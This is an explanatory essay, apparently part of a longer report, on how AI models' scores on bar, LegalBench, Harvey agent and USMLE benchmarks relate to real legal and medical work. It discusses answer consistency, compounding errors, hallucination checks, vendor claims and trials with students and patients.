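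Two models can both score 97% on an exam but differ in how stable their answers are. One might always miss the same three questions in 100, while the other has a 97% chance of getting each question right on every attempt. If an examiner runs the exam four times and counts only the questions a model gets right every time, the first still scores 97%, but the second scores about 0.97⁴, or 89%. The second is harder to work with because its users can't learn which questions to avoid, or count on it to repeat a correct answer.

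Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference for 18 models from leading developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their test, published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 86%. The best model reached 92%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

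Each of the five models solved every group at least sometimes, so they could do the tasks but failed to do them consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and what it achieved every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points, so the weaker models were far less dependable than their best answers suggest.

These figures don't apply directly to law. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, which makes the test harder than a random set of easy questions. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and legal work is mostly text. Letting the models reason for longer helped much more on text than on pictures, so a leading model is probably more consistent on a contract than on a photograph.

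Results on text questions can also be unstable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave 21 models reworded versions of standard test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the median model got 94% right in the original wording, but 18% of those right answers turned wrong under at least one rewording. Rewording also turned 64% of the wrong answers right at least once, so the original wording was not especially favorable to the models. Depending on the model, between 8% and 82% of right answers turned wrong at least once.

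Small error rates add up in legal documents because one document contains many statements. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each citation right and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has only about a 54% chance of having them all right. This is a rough estimate because real errors tend to cluster, but it shows why a lawyer has to check a brief even from a model that would get an A on the exam. Testers could make law exam scores more informative with little extra work. The data from Martínez's rerun, for example, could show how many of the 200 MBE questions GPT-4 got right every time.

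## How exam scores compare with performance on legal work

In November 2026, the best models met about 96% of the requirements in a set of realistic legal assignments, but they met every requirement in only about a quarter of the assignments. Critics had argued since 2023 that an exam score can't predict how a model will do at legal work, because an exam doesn't measure the same thing in a model as in a person. They seem to have been right that you can't tell much from a high score about how much work a model can finish. But models that do better on short legal questions also tend to do better legal work.

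### Why a bar exam may measure something different in a model

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, thought GPT-4 had probably memorized some test questions, but their main objection would apply even if every question were new. A model's training data is so large that it contains something close to almost any exam question, so the model can answer with shallower reasoning than a person needs. A model that matches the question to similar ones may not have the skill that a law graduate uses to work out the answer and will need again in a client's case.

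They also argued that bar exams stress legal knowledge over practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standardized way. Language models are best at knowledge. A bar exam question supplies the facts, for example, but a lawyer whose client has fallen out with a business partner first has to find out what happened.

Human candidates take the exam without books. Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes it open-book, because the model retains so much of its training text, and that its score therefore overstates its ability relative to people's. "Open-book" is a slight exaggeration, since GPT-4 couldn't look anything up and got some rules wrong. It relied on an enormous but imperfect memory, which is a big advantage in an exam but a smaller one at work, where lawyers can look up the law.

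The bar exam's drafting tasks remove most of this advantage, because every candidate works from the same packet of legal materials. GPT-4 scored about as well on them as on the essays. As far as those marks can be trusted, this suggests that it could do more than recall.

In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) found that legal tasks vary greatly in how easily anyone can evaluate AI on them, depending partly on how clear the correct answer is. If a program sorts requests for legal advice by area of law, a tester can compare its labels with those of lawyers. Preparing a court filing has no comparable set of correct answers, yet AI that could do it well would matter far more to the profession. The easiest tasks to test are therefore often not the ones a buyer most wants to know about.

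### Replies to the argument

Katz and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the bar exam, wrote that its abilities "highlight the floor, not the ceiling, of future application". This was correct as a prediction about later models. But a pass doesn't guarantee a minimum level of competence, since a model that passes may still be unable to do things that every law graduate can do.

Another reply is that the bar exam is a disputed measure of human lawyers too. Martínez accepts this and raises several of the same objections to using the exam for people and for models. The reply answers anyone who thinks the exam is a sound test for people and a bad one only for models. But it doesn't support a company's advertising, because if a state can learn little from the exam about which graduates will make good lawyers, a law firm can't learn much from it about GPT-4.

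Models have also improved greatly. In March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals far-fetched, and pointed out that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 census, elevator operator. Their advice on method is still sound, whatever one thinks of that forecast now. They wanted researchers to test models on the tasks that professionals do and to study professionals who use AI in their jobs, and researchers have since done both.

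### LegalBench

LegalBench is a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, most of them much shorter than a real assignment. It covers six skills: spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule, applying a rule, predicting the outcome, interpreting a legal text, and recognizing what an argument is meant to do. The software company Harvey classifies LegalBench as a test of legal knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a task.

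On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard with 88.6%, and the top ten models were within 1.6 points of each other. GPT-3.5 scored 64.4% and GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 80.5%. That gain was about twice as large as the gain from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Fable 5.

Models may not be able to get much closer to 100% on LegalBench, because some of its questions are unclear. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives the example "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notice that a lawsuit has begun. Two models got no credit for naming Rule 5, which covers the papers the parties send each other later, although Vals AI acknowledges that both rules deal with notice. A lawyer would probably ask which notice the questioner meant. LegalBench can still be used to identify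 a weak model, but it is no longer much use for comparing the leading ones.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools to open and search files and write documents. In one task, the agent receives contracts and an internal memo from a company that is up for sale. It must find the clauses that restrict a change of ownership or a transfer of the contract, and write a report for the lawyers on the deal. According to ClawdBytes (2026), the checklist for this task has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents.

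A task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. ClawdBytes quotes Harvey as explaining that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". Either of the missing risks could change the price.

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported Harvey's first scores in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 0.8%. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported results on 120 private tasks that Harvey had supplied. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed none of the tasks. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, at 27.1%.

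These scores come from different versions of the test, with different software and judges, so the rise from 7.1% to 27.1% isn't an exact measure of progress. Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. Even if each had blocked a different task, 103 of the 120 tasks would still have been passable, and a score of 7.1% would equal about 8.3% on those, so the correction explains little of the rise. Results within a single version are better evidence. On Vals AI's November board, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed 7.1% of tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, passed 16.3%.

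A score of 27% on only 120 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points. The top five models on that leaderboard scored between 23.3% and 27.1%, which is too close to rank them with any confidence.

Grupen and colleagues also found that agents that checked their draft and then changed it had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that never reviewed it had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model's pass rate is 7.1%, but better models may simply revise more often. The bar exam can hardly test how well candidates revise, since they have about 30 minutes for each essay.

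### Why the pass rates are so low

As with the citations in a brief, small error rates add up. With n criteria and an independent chance p of meeting each one, a model's chance of passing the whole task is

P = pⁿ.

A model that meets 95% of criteria sounds excellent, but with 40 criteria its chance of passing is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of passing a task with 40 criteria |
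| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 67% |

Vals AI gives the share of criteria met and the share of tasks passed for eight leading models, and all eight fit the formula if n is between about 30 and 37. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and passed 16.3%. So the low pass rates come mainly from the number of requirements in each task, not necessarily from weakness in any particular part of the work. Small improvements also have large effects. With 35 criteria, going from 96.3% to 98% on each would raise the pass rate from 27% to 49%.

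Whether all-pass grading is the right standard depends on what happens to the work next. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argued in September that models don't need to reach 99.9%, because they are already very useful if an experienced lawyer supervises them. By the same formula, a model that meets 96.3% of 35 criteria would miss at most one in about 63% of tasks. Such a draft would help a partner if any mistake were easy to find, but it would save little time if the only way to find it were to reread every contract. Harvey's criteria cover structure and citation as well as legal conclusions, so some failed drafts may have only a minor fault.

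The published scores compare models only with each other. A junior lawyer with the same documents would surely miss some of the 57 points in the company-sale task, and the scores don't show how often junior lawyers would pass. The bar exam has plenty of human scores for comparison, but it isn't real legal work.

Models also do the grading. GPT-4o passed Polish judgments that the official committee failed, which suggests that model judges may be too lenient. Detailed criteria should help with that, but when a draft must meet every criterion to pass, the result is also very sensitive to wrongful rejections. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria a draft has met would fail a perfect draft about 30% of the time if there were 35 criteria. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both average the verdicts of several judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's errors but not of errors that the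 judges share.

### Harvey's commercial interest

Harvey sells AI software to lawyers. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, the OpenAI-backed company sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for years, and has now trained its own model. Unlike Casetext, which stood to gain from a high score for GPT-4, Harvey gains if general-purpose models look inadequate by themselves, since its customers can buy access to those models directly.

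Harvey's interest shows most in the advice that Grupen and colleagues draw from their results. They found that a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas, and concluded that the strongest products will combine several models, as Harvey's did. GPT-5.5 led one of those groups, although it passed only 2.1% of all tasks. If Harvey used a set of 120 tasks, as the outside testers did, GPT-5.5 passed only two or three, which is far too few to establish that it is better than the other models at one kind of law.

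Two outside companies have since run the benchmark and also found low pass rates, so Harvey isn't understating the models' scores. But Harvey wrote the tasks and the criteria, and a legal publisher or law firm might have written easier ones.

### Whether short questions predict longer work

Eleven models appear under the same name on both of Vals AI's leaderboards, so readers can compare their scores on short questions with their results on full assignments.

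| Model | LegalBench, October 2026 | Legal Agent Benchmark, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3% | 27.1% |
| Wonder Full | 87.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0% | 12.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2% | 12.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.8% | 14.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4% | 18.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 83.9% | 10.4% |
| Hy4 Preview | 83.8% | 8.8% |
| Inkling Small | 83.0% | 2.9% |
| Inkling | 83.0% | 3.8% |
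| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.4% | 10.8% |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same order). This suggests that scores on short legal questions are some indication of a model's usefulness. A law firm choosing between two models on this list by LegalBench score alone would usually have picked the better one.

The size of a model's lead on LegalBench did not indicate how many more assignments it would pass. Gemini 4 Argon beat Inkling Small by only 5 points on LegalBench but passed nine times as many assignments. The correlation between LegalBench scores and assignments passed also has exceptions. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 took the top two places on LegalBench, yet their successor, Fable 5.2, passed only 5.0% of the assignments on Vals AI's board. Eleven models are a small sample, and the correlation may reflect general ability more than anything specific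 to law.

### Counting invented facts

A document can satisfy a checklist and still contain a false statement that the checklist doesn't cover. The latest version of the benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore compares each document with the task's source files, and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. In early December 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, which has its own legal search index, scored highest at 20.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.0%.

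Several models did far worse with this check than on Vals AI's board, which doesn't have it.

| Model | Tasks passed without the check | Tasks passed with the check | Material hallucinations per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
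| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The three OpenAI models rarely invented anything, and their scores are about the same on both boards. The first three models in the table lost around half their passes. Vals AI warns that the two boards aren't comparable, and Fable 5.2 doesn't fit the pattern, so the hallucination check may not account for all of the difference. But counting hallucinations would have moved Wonder Full from well above GPT-6.2 Astra to slightly below it in a buyer's ranking.

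The work has also become cheaper. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $51 per task in Harvey's May test, while Astra for Law cost about $7 on Artificial Analysis's board and passed a much larger share of the tasks.

### Law professors' blind comparisons

Some direct comparisons with people favor the models. In a contracts study that Stanford University (2026) announced in June, law professors preferred AI answers 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of the answers by other professors (Stanford Law School, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*).

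Sarath Sanga of Yale, one of the researchers, said they wanted to know whether AI could meet the standard lawyers use to judge each other's arguments, since two opposing legal arguments can both be good. The researchers adjusted the AI answers to match the length and structure of the professors' answers, so the models didn't win just by writing more. The models met the standard, doing about as well as the best professor in the study.

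The study's result is strong evidence against the view that models can only match answers to a key. But its questions were typical of a contracts course, and the models' training data will have included many explanations of the same points. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about familiar questions therefore applies here almost as much as it does to the bar exam. The models also didn't have to search a client's files or work out which facts mattered, both of which Harvey's tasks require. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said that the team was not calling for the wholesale adoption of AI tutors, but that blanket skepticism might be equally unwarranted.

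### Trials with law students

A lawyer will usually check and edit what a model writes, so a firm needs to know whether its lawyers do better with AI than without it. A researcher who has run trials comparing the two argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that this question matters more than whether AI can do legal tasks by itself.

The first results, with GPT-4, were modest. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) had students take law school exams with and without the model's help. GPT-4 significantly improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not their complex essays.

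In a second trial, 60 students each did four tasks, such as drafting a complaint and writing a memo to a client (Legal Futures, *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*). *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports that GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. People who had read that GPT-4 outscored 90% of bar candidates would probably have expected a larger improvement in quality.

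*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; results first released in 2025) tested two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and vLex's Vincent AI. o1-preview is an early reasoning model. Vincent AI, made by a legal publisher, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Needham (2025) explains the design in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. The researchers consulted working lawyers to develop six tasks, including a client email, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint. Each of 127 students did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI, assigned at random. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

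LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results.

| Result | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 11 | 3 |

Both tools made the work clearer, better organized and more professional. A model's writing is most likely to impress a grader in these qualities, as when the Polish judgments impressed GPT-4o. But o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks, which GPT-4 had not done reliably. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and o1-preview clearly improved it only when the students had to analyze a single document that came with the task.

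Neither tool improved the quality of the one contract, a non-disclosure agreement, although contracts had been GPT-4's best multiple-choice subject on the bar exam. The two results come from different models, so they don't conflict. Drafting a good contract also takes different skills from knowing contract law, and the multiple-choice half of the exam tests only knowledge of the law.

The hallucination counts are low. In roughly 254 pieces of work with each tool, there was about one hallucination in every 23 pieces with o1-preview and one in every 85 with Vincent AI. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many as those without AI. The difference between the tools is suggestive but not conclusive, since two equally reliable tools would split 14 hallucinations at least this unevenly about 6% of the time.

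The draft of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported productivity gains of 34% to 140%, and the journal version reports 50% to 130%. If productivity means quality per hour, a student whose work was 28% better and took 28% less time would gain about 78%. The largest figures therefore probably depend on how the researchers averaged the students' results. The separate figures for time and quality are easier to interpret.

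Two law firms and the researchers' own law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex gave no money but provided free access to their products. The people who graded the students' work had no apparent stake in either company, so the study is better evidence than a vendor's demonstration.

There is less evidence from practicing lawyers, and most of it comes from their firms. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says* (2024) reported that lawyers at Ashurst wrote first drafts of briefs in about half the usual time. In 2025 Gowling WLG's Canadian firm had more than 300 lawyers and other staff try seven AI tools for 12 weeks. According to Gowling WLG's *A practical playbook for generative AI in legal practice*, the firm learned where the tools add value and where they bring new risks, but did not find a case for "wholesale transformation".

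A later trial suggests that the benefit depends on how good the lawyer's own work is. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment in which about 100 law students combined several legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. Students who used AI to combine the sources did so 50% to 70% better, and faster. They also did better at applying the sources, which everyone had to do without AI, so using AI had not weakened their reasoning within the experiment.

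In the last step, everyone used AI to revise their drafts. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse. Experienced lawyers are more likely than students to start with a strong draft, so they may gain less from a model's rewrite. The trial included no practicing lawyers, and its tasks were more structured than much of the work lawyers do.

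## Medical exam claims and what happens when patients use the models

Companies that build medical AI have advertised exam scores much as OpenAI and Casetext did, and in August 2025 one of them announced a score of 100%. Models now answer nearly all medical exam questions correctly. This accuracy may not help a patient, who has to describe the problem well and then decide what to do with the answer. When Oxford researchers tested three models with the public in 2024, people who used a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who relied on their usual sources, such as a search engine.

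### The exam and its 60% pass mark

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is a series of three exams, called Steps, that most American doctors must pass before they can practice without supervision. Steps 1 and 2 are multiple-choice tests of medical science and patient care, and Step 3 adds 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient's treatment.

Reports about AI usually give the USMLE pass mark as 60%. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, candidates typically have to get about 60% of the questions right, but the exact percentage differs between Steps and between versions of the same Step. The examiners set the level of proficiency required to pass and adjust for the difficulty of each version, as NCBE does for the bar exam.

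Outside researchers can't test a model on a real USMLE because the questions are secret. Instead, they use official sample questions or MedQA, a public set of exam-style questions that its makers took mostly from test-preparation websites. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) explain why the 60% pass mark doesn't apply well to either. They work for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps to run the exam, so they could compare the samples with real exams. The samples for Steps 1 and 2 were about as hard as real exams, but the Step 3 sample was noticeably easier, so a score just above 60% on it would probably mean a fail on the real exam. MedQA's questions may be easier or harder than real ones, so there is no basis for applying the pass mark to them.

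The samples are also short. Step 1 has about 280 questions and its sample has 120, so a score of 60% on the sample has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

Even a real pass would be a modest achievement by doctors' standards. Yaneva and colleagues note that first-time candidates from accredited schools score about two standard deviations above the pass mark on average. If their scores follow a bell curve, a model that barely passed would score lower than about 98% of them.

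### ChatGPT near the pass mark

The first widely reported claim came from Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*. They tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on the official June 2022 sample questions, leaving out those with images. Some of the researchers worked for AnsibleHealth, an online lung clinic whose doctors had begun to use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing appeal letters to insurers.

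ChatGPT often failed to settle on one answer. Kung and colleagues calculated its accuracy twice, once excluding these responses and once counting them as wrong, as the real exam does with unanswered questions. Yaneva and colleagues later gave ChatGPT the sample questions three times, using the real exam's scoring rule and including the text of questions that had images.

| Exam | Kung and colleagues, unclear answers left out | Kung and colleagues, unclear answers counted as wrong | Yaneva and colleagues, three tries |
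| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 55.8% | 36.1% | 60.8% to 64.2% |
| Step 2 | 59.1% | 56.9% | 67.5% to 71.7% |
| Step 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% | 58.4% to 63.5% |

Kung and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three exams. This is fair only if one leaves out the unclear answers. When they are counted, ChatGPT's score on Step 1 is 36%, far below a pass. A January 2023 MedPage Today headline, quoted by Yaneva and colleagues, went further and began "AI passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam".

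In February 2023 USMLE (2023) replied that there was "insufficient evidence to support the current claims that AI can pass". The exam's own researchers, Yaneva and colleagues, nevertheless reported higher scores than Kung and colleagues had, and judged the results consistent with passing Steps 1 and 2. They thought ChatGPT would probably have fallen short on a real Step 3, where the questions are harder and the simulations also count.

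The totals in the last column barely changed between tries, but on 76 of the 377 questions (20%), ChatGPT was right on one try and wrong on another. A student using it to study for the exam could not have known which answers were unstable, since Yaneva and colleagues found that it sounded equally confident either way.

ChatGPT also made mistakes on different questions from the ones people find hard. The correlation between its results and those of real candidates was 0.22 on Step 1, 0.23 on Step 2 and 0.03 on Step 3, where 1 would mean a perfect match. An examiner can usually assume that a student who got the hard questions right would manage the easy ones, but that assumption was unsafe with ChatGPT.

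### Google's "expert" doctor

Med-PaLM is a version of Google's PaLM language model adapted to medicine. Google Research's *Med-PaLM* describes it as "the first AI system to surpass the pass mark" because it scored 67.6% on MedQA, which Google specified was made up of USMLE-style questions. But the 60% pass mark is for the real USMLE, and nobody had shown that it was the right one for MedQA.

On March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Google announced Med-PaLM 2. In *Our latest health AI research updates*, Matias and Corrado (2023) wrote that the model "consistently performed at an 'expert' doctor level on medical exam questions", scoring 85%. They didn't explain what score counts as expert level. As with GPT-4's launch, the announcement included a warning, in the next paragraph, that Google's evaluation had found "significant gaps when it comes to answering medical questions".

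*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Mahdavi et al., 2023) reports a final MedQA score of 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2. In the same paper, physicians judged answers to 1,066 consumer medical questions and preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' on eight of nine measures of clinical usefulness. This comparison is better evidence for a hospital assessing a question-answering service than any exam result. However, the judges were physicians, who can tell which parts of an answer matter, and the comparison didn't test what a patient would do after reading an answer.

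### GPT-4 on official practice exams

Four researchers at Microsoft and one at OpenAI tested GPT-4 on better material: the official sample exam and NBME's self-assessments, a set of 2,173 practice questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), they reported that GPT-4 "exceeds the passing score on USMLE by over 20 points".

| Question set | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-3.5, five examples |
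| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessments | 83.8% | 86.7% | 53.6% |
| Sample exam | 84.3% | 86.7% | 58.8% |

The paper's introduction presents the 86.7% scores as GPT-4's results without examples, but the tables show that the prompts for those scores included five worked examples. The claim of more than 20 points is true with or without the examples.

Nori and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have been trained on the questions, because NBME keeps them behind a paywall. The sample exam can't have been behind one, since Kung and colleagues had downloaded it from the exam's public website. But the sample came out in June 2022, well after most of GPT-4's training data ends, and GPT-4 scored almost the same on both sets. The researchers also gave GPT-4 material from the questions and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. It reproduced items from SQuAD, a well-known public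 reading test, nearly word for word 17% of the time, but never got even halfway to a match on the medical questions. They acknowledge that this method can miss memorized text. Overall, though, the evidence against memorization is about as good as it is for the bar exam, and better than for the LSAT.

Most surprisingly, a version of GPT-4 that could read only text correctly answered between 68% and 80% of the questions that referred to a picture or graph. One question describes a man who has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals, mentions a photograph of his esophagus, and asks for the most likely cause. GPT-4 correctly chose a muscle that relaxes too often, and explained that this is the most common cause of acid reflux, whatever the photograph shows.

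Answering from the typical case is good exam technique and a sensible guess. But a doctor looks down a patient's throat partly to rule out something rarer and worse, which a model answering this way would miss. Both approaches get the same exam score when the typical answer is correct.

Nori and colleagues warned that their figures "may not be indicative of the true performance of GPT-4" on a live exam, because they had not tested GPT-4 on Step 3 simulations and had no access to recent real questions.

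They also found that GPT-4 estimated its own accuracy much better than GPT-3.5 did. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. But a patient chatting with GPT-4 didn't see these probabilities. The researchers read them from the model's scores for each answer option, and ordinary conversation doesn't have answer options.

### OpenEvidence's perfect score

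OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors, said in 2023 that its system was the first AI to score over 90% on the USMLE and that it made 24% fewer errors than GPT-4. *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam* (Roger, 2023) reports that the company used the official 2022 sample exam.

Two years later, OpenEvidence (2025) announced "the first AI in history to score a perfect 100%" on the exam. The press release presents this as a USMLE score and never calls the questions a sample. The real exam is secret, so the company must have used published questions. If it used the 2022 sample, the questions and their official answers had been available for three years and could have been in the system's training data.

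Other companies reported similar scores. Dendritic Health claimed 100% for its own product, Neural Consult, on 94, 109 and 122 questions from the three Steps. These add up to 325, the number of text-only questions that Yaneva and colleagues counted in the official sample, so this was probably the same sample with the image questions removed. A system that gets one question in 100 wrong would still get a perfect score on 325 questions about 4% of the time. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own test. These scores are all so close to the maximum that the exam can't help a hospital choose between the systems.

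OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, was more restrained than the press release. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, he agreed that an exam score is not the best way to evaluate the product in a clinical context, and described the result as "strictly applicable to helping future doctors" prepare for the exam. An exam score is relevant to advertising the free study tool the company was launching. But the release also mentions that over 40% of American physicians use OpenEvidence to support clinical decisions, and a reader could easily have taken the perfect score as a recommendation for that use.

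### Removing the right answer

Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested whether models were reasoning through medical questions or recognizing them. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes the design. The researchers took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was now the only right choice, which left 68 questions.

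Suppose the change removes the relaxing muscle from the options in the heartburn question from Nori and colleagues' paper, leaving answers such as excess stomach hormone and too little saliva. Someone who understands reflux can reject them all, but a model that selects the option that best fits a typical heartburn case might choose the hormone.

The researchers tested six models and asked each to reason step by step. PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting* lists them as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers, but it's not so* gives results for three of the six.

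| Model | Questions lost, out of 68 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 9% |
| ChatGPT | 18 | 26% |
| Llama | 26 | 38% |

Scimex calls these wrong answers, but the figures are probably the additional errors each model made after the change, because 38% is also the largest drop in accuracy the researchers found.

A drop of 38% is a serious fault in a model that seemed to know the material, but it doesn't show that the model was only matching patterns. "None of the above" questions are harder for people too, because they have to rule out every other option instead of just finding the best one. Models have also practiced on thousands of exam questions in which one of the medical options was correct, and a student with the same training might distrust "none of the other answers" for that reason alone. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need results from doctors on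 the same 68 questions.

The differences between models matter more than the average. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost far less than Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model. That suggests the weakness was already shrinking in early 2025. Companies have since replaced all six models.

### Giving the models to the public

Exam questions describe the patient in a doctor's words and include everything the candidate needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an ordinary person has to describe the patient. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026, but the team collected the data between August and October 2024. Andrew Bean of Oxford also led *Measuring what Matters*, the review of how well benchmarks measure what they claim to.

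Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache, which could be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions to consider in each scenario. Because the scenarios were new, no model could have seen them in training.

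The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the internet. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

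They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of correctly naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, which works out to a success rate of a little under half. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

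### Where the conversation broke down

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the correct answer got lost.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

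The first loss happened because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

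The second loss, between the models' suggestions and participants' final answers, was larger. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but under 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, so roughly half of the good suggestions never reached the final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

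The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another gave someone in Britain an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

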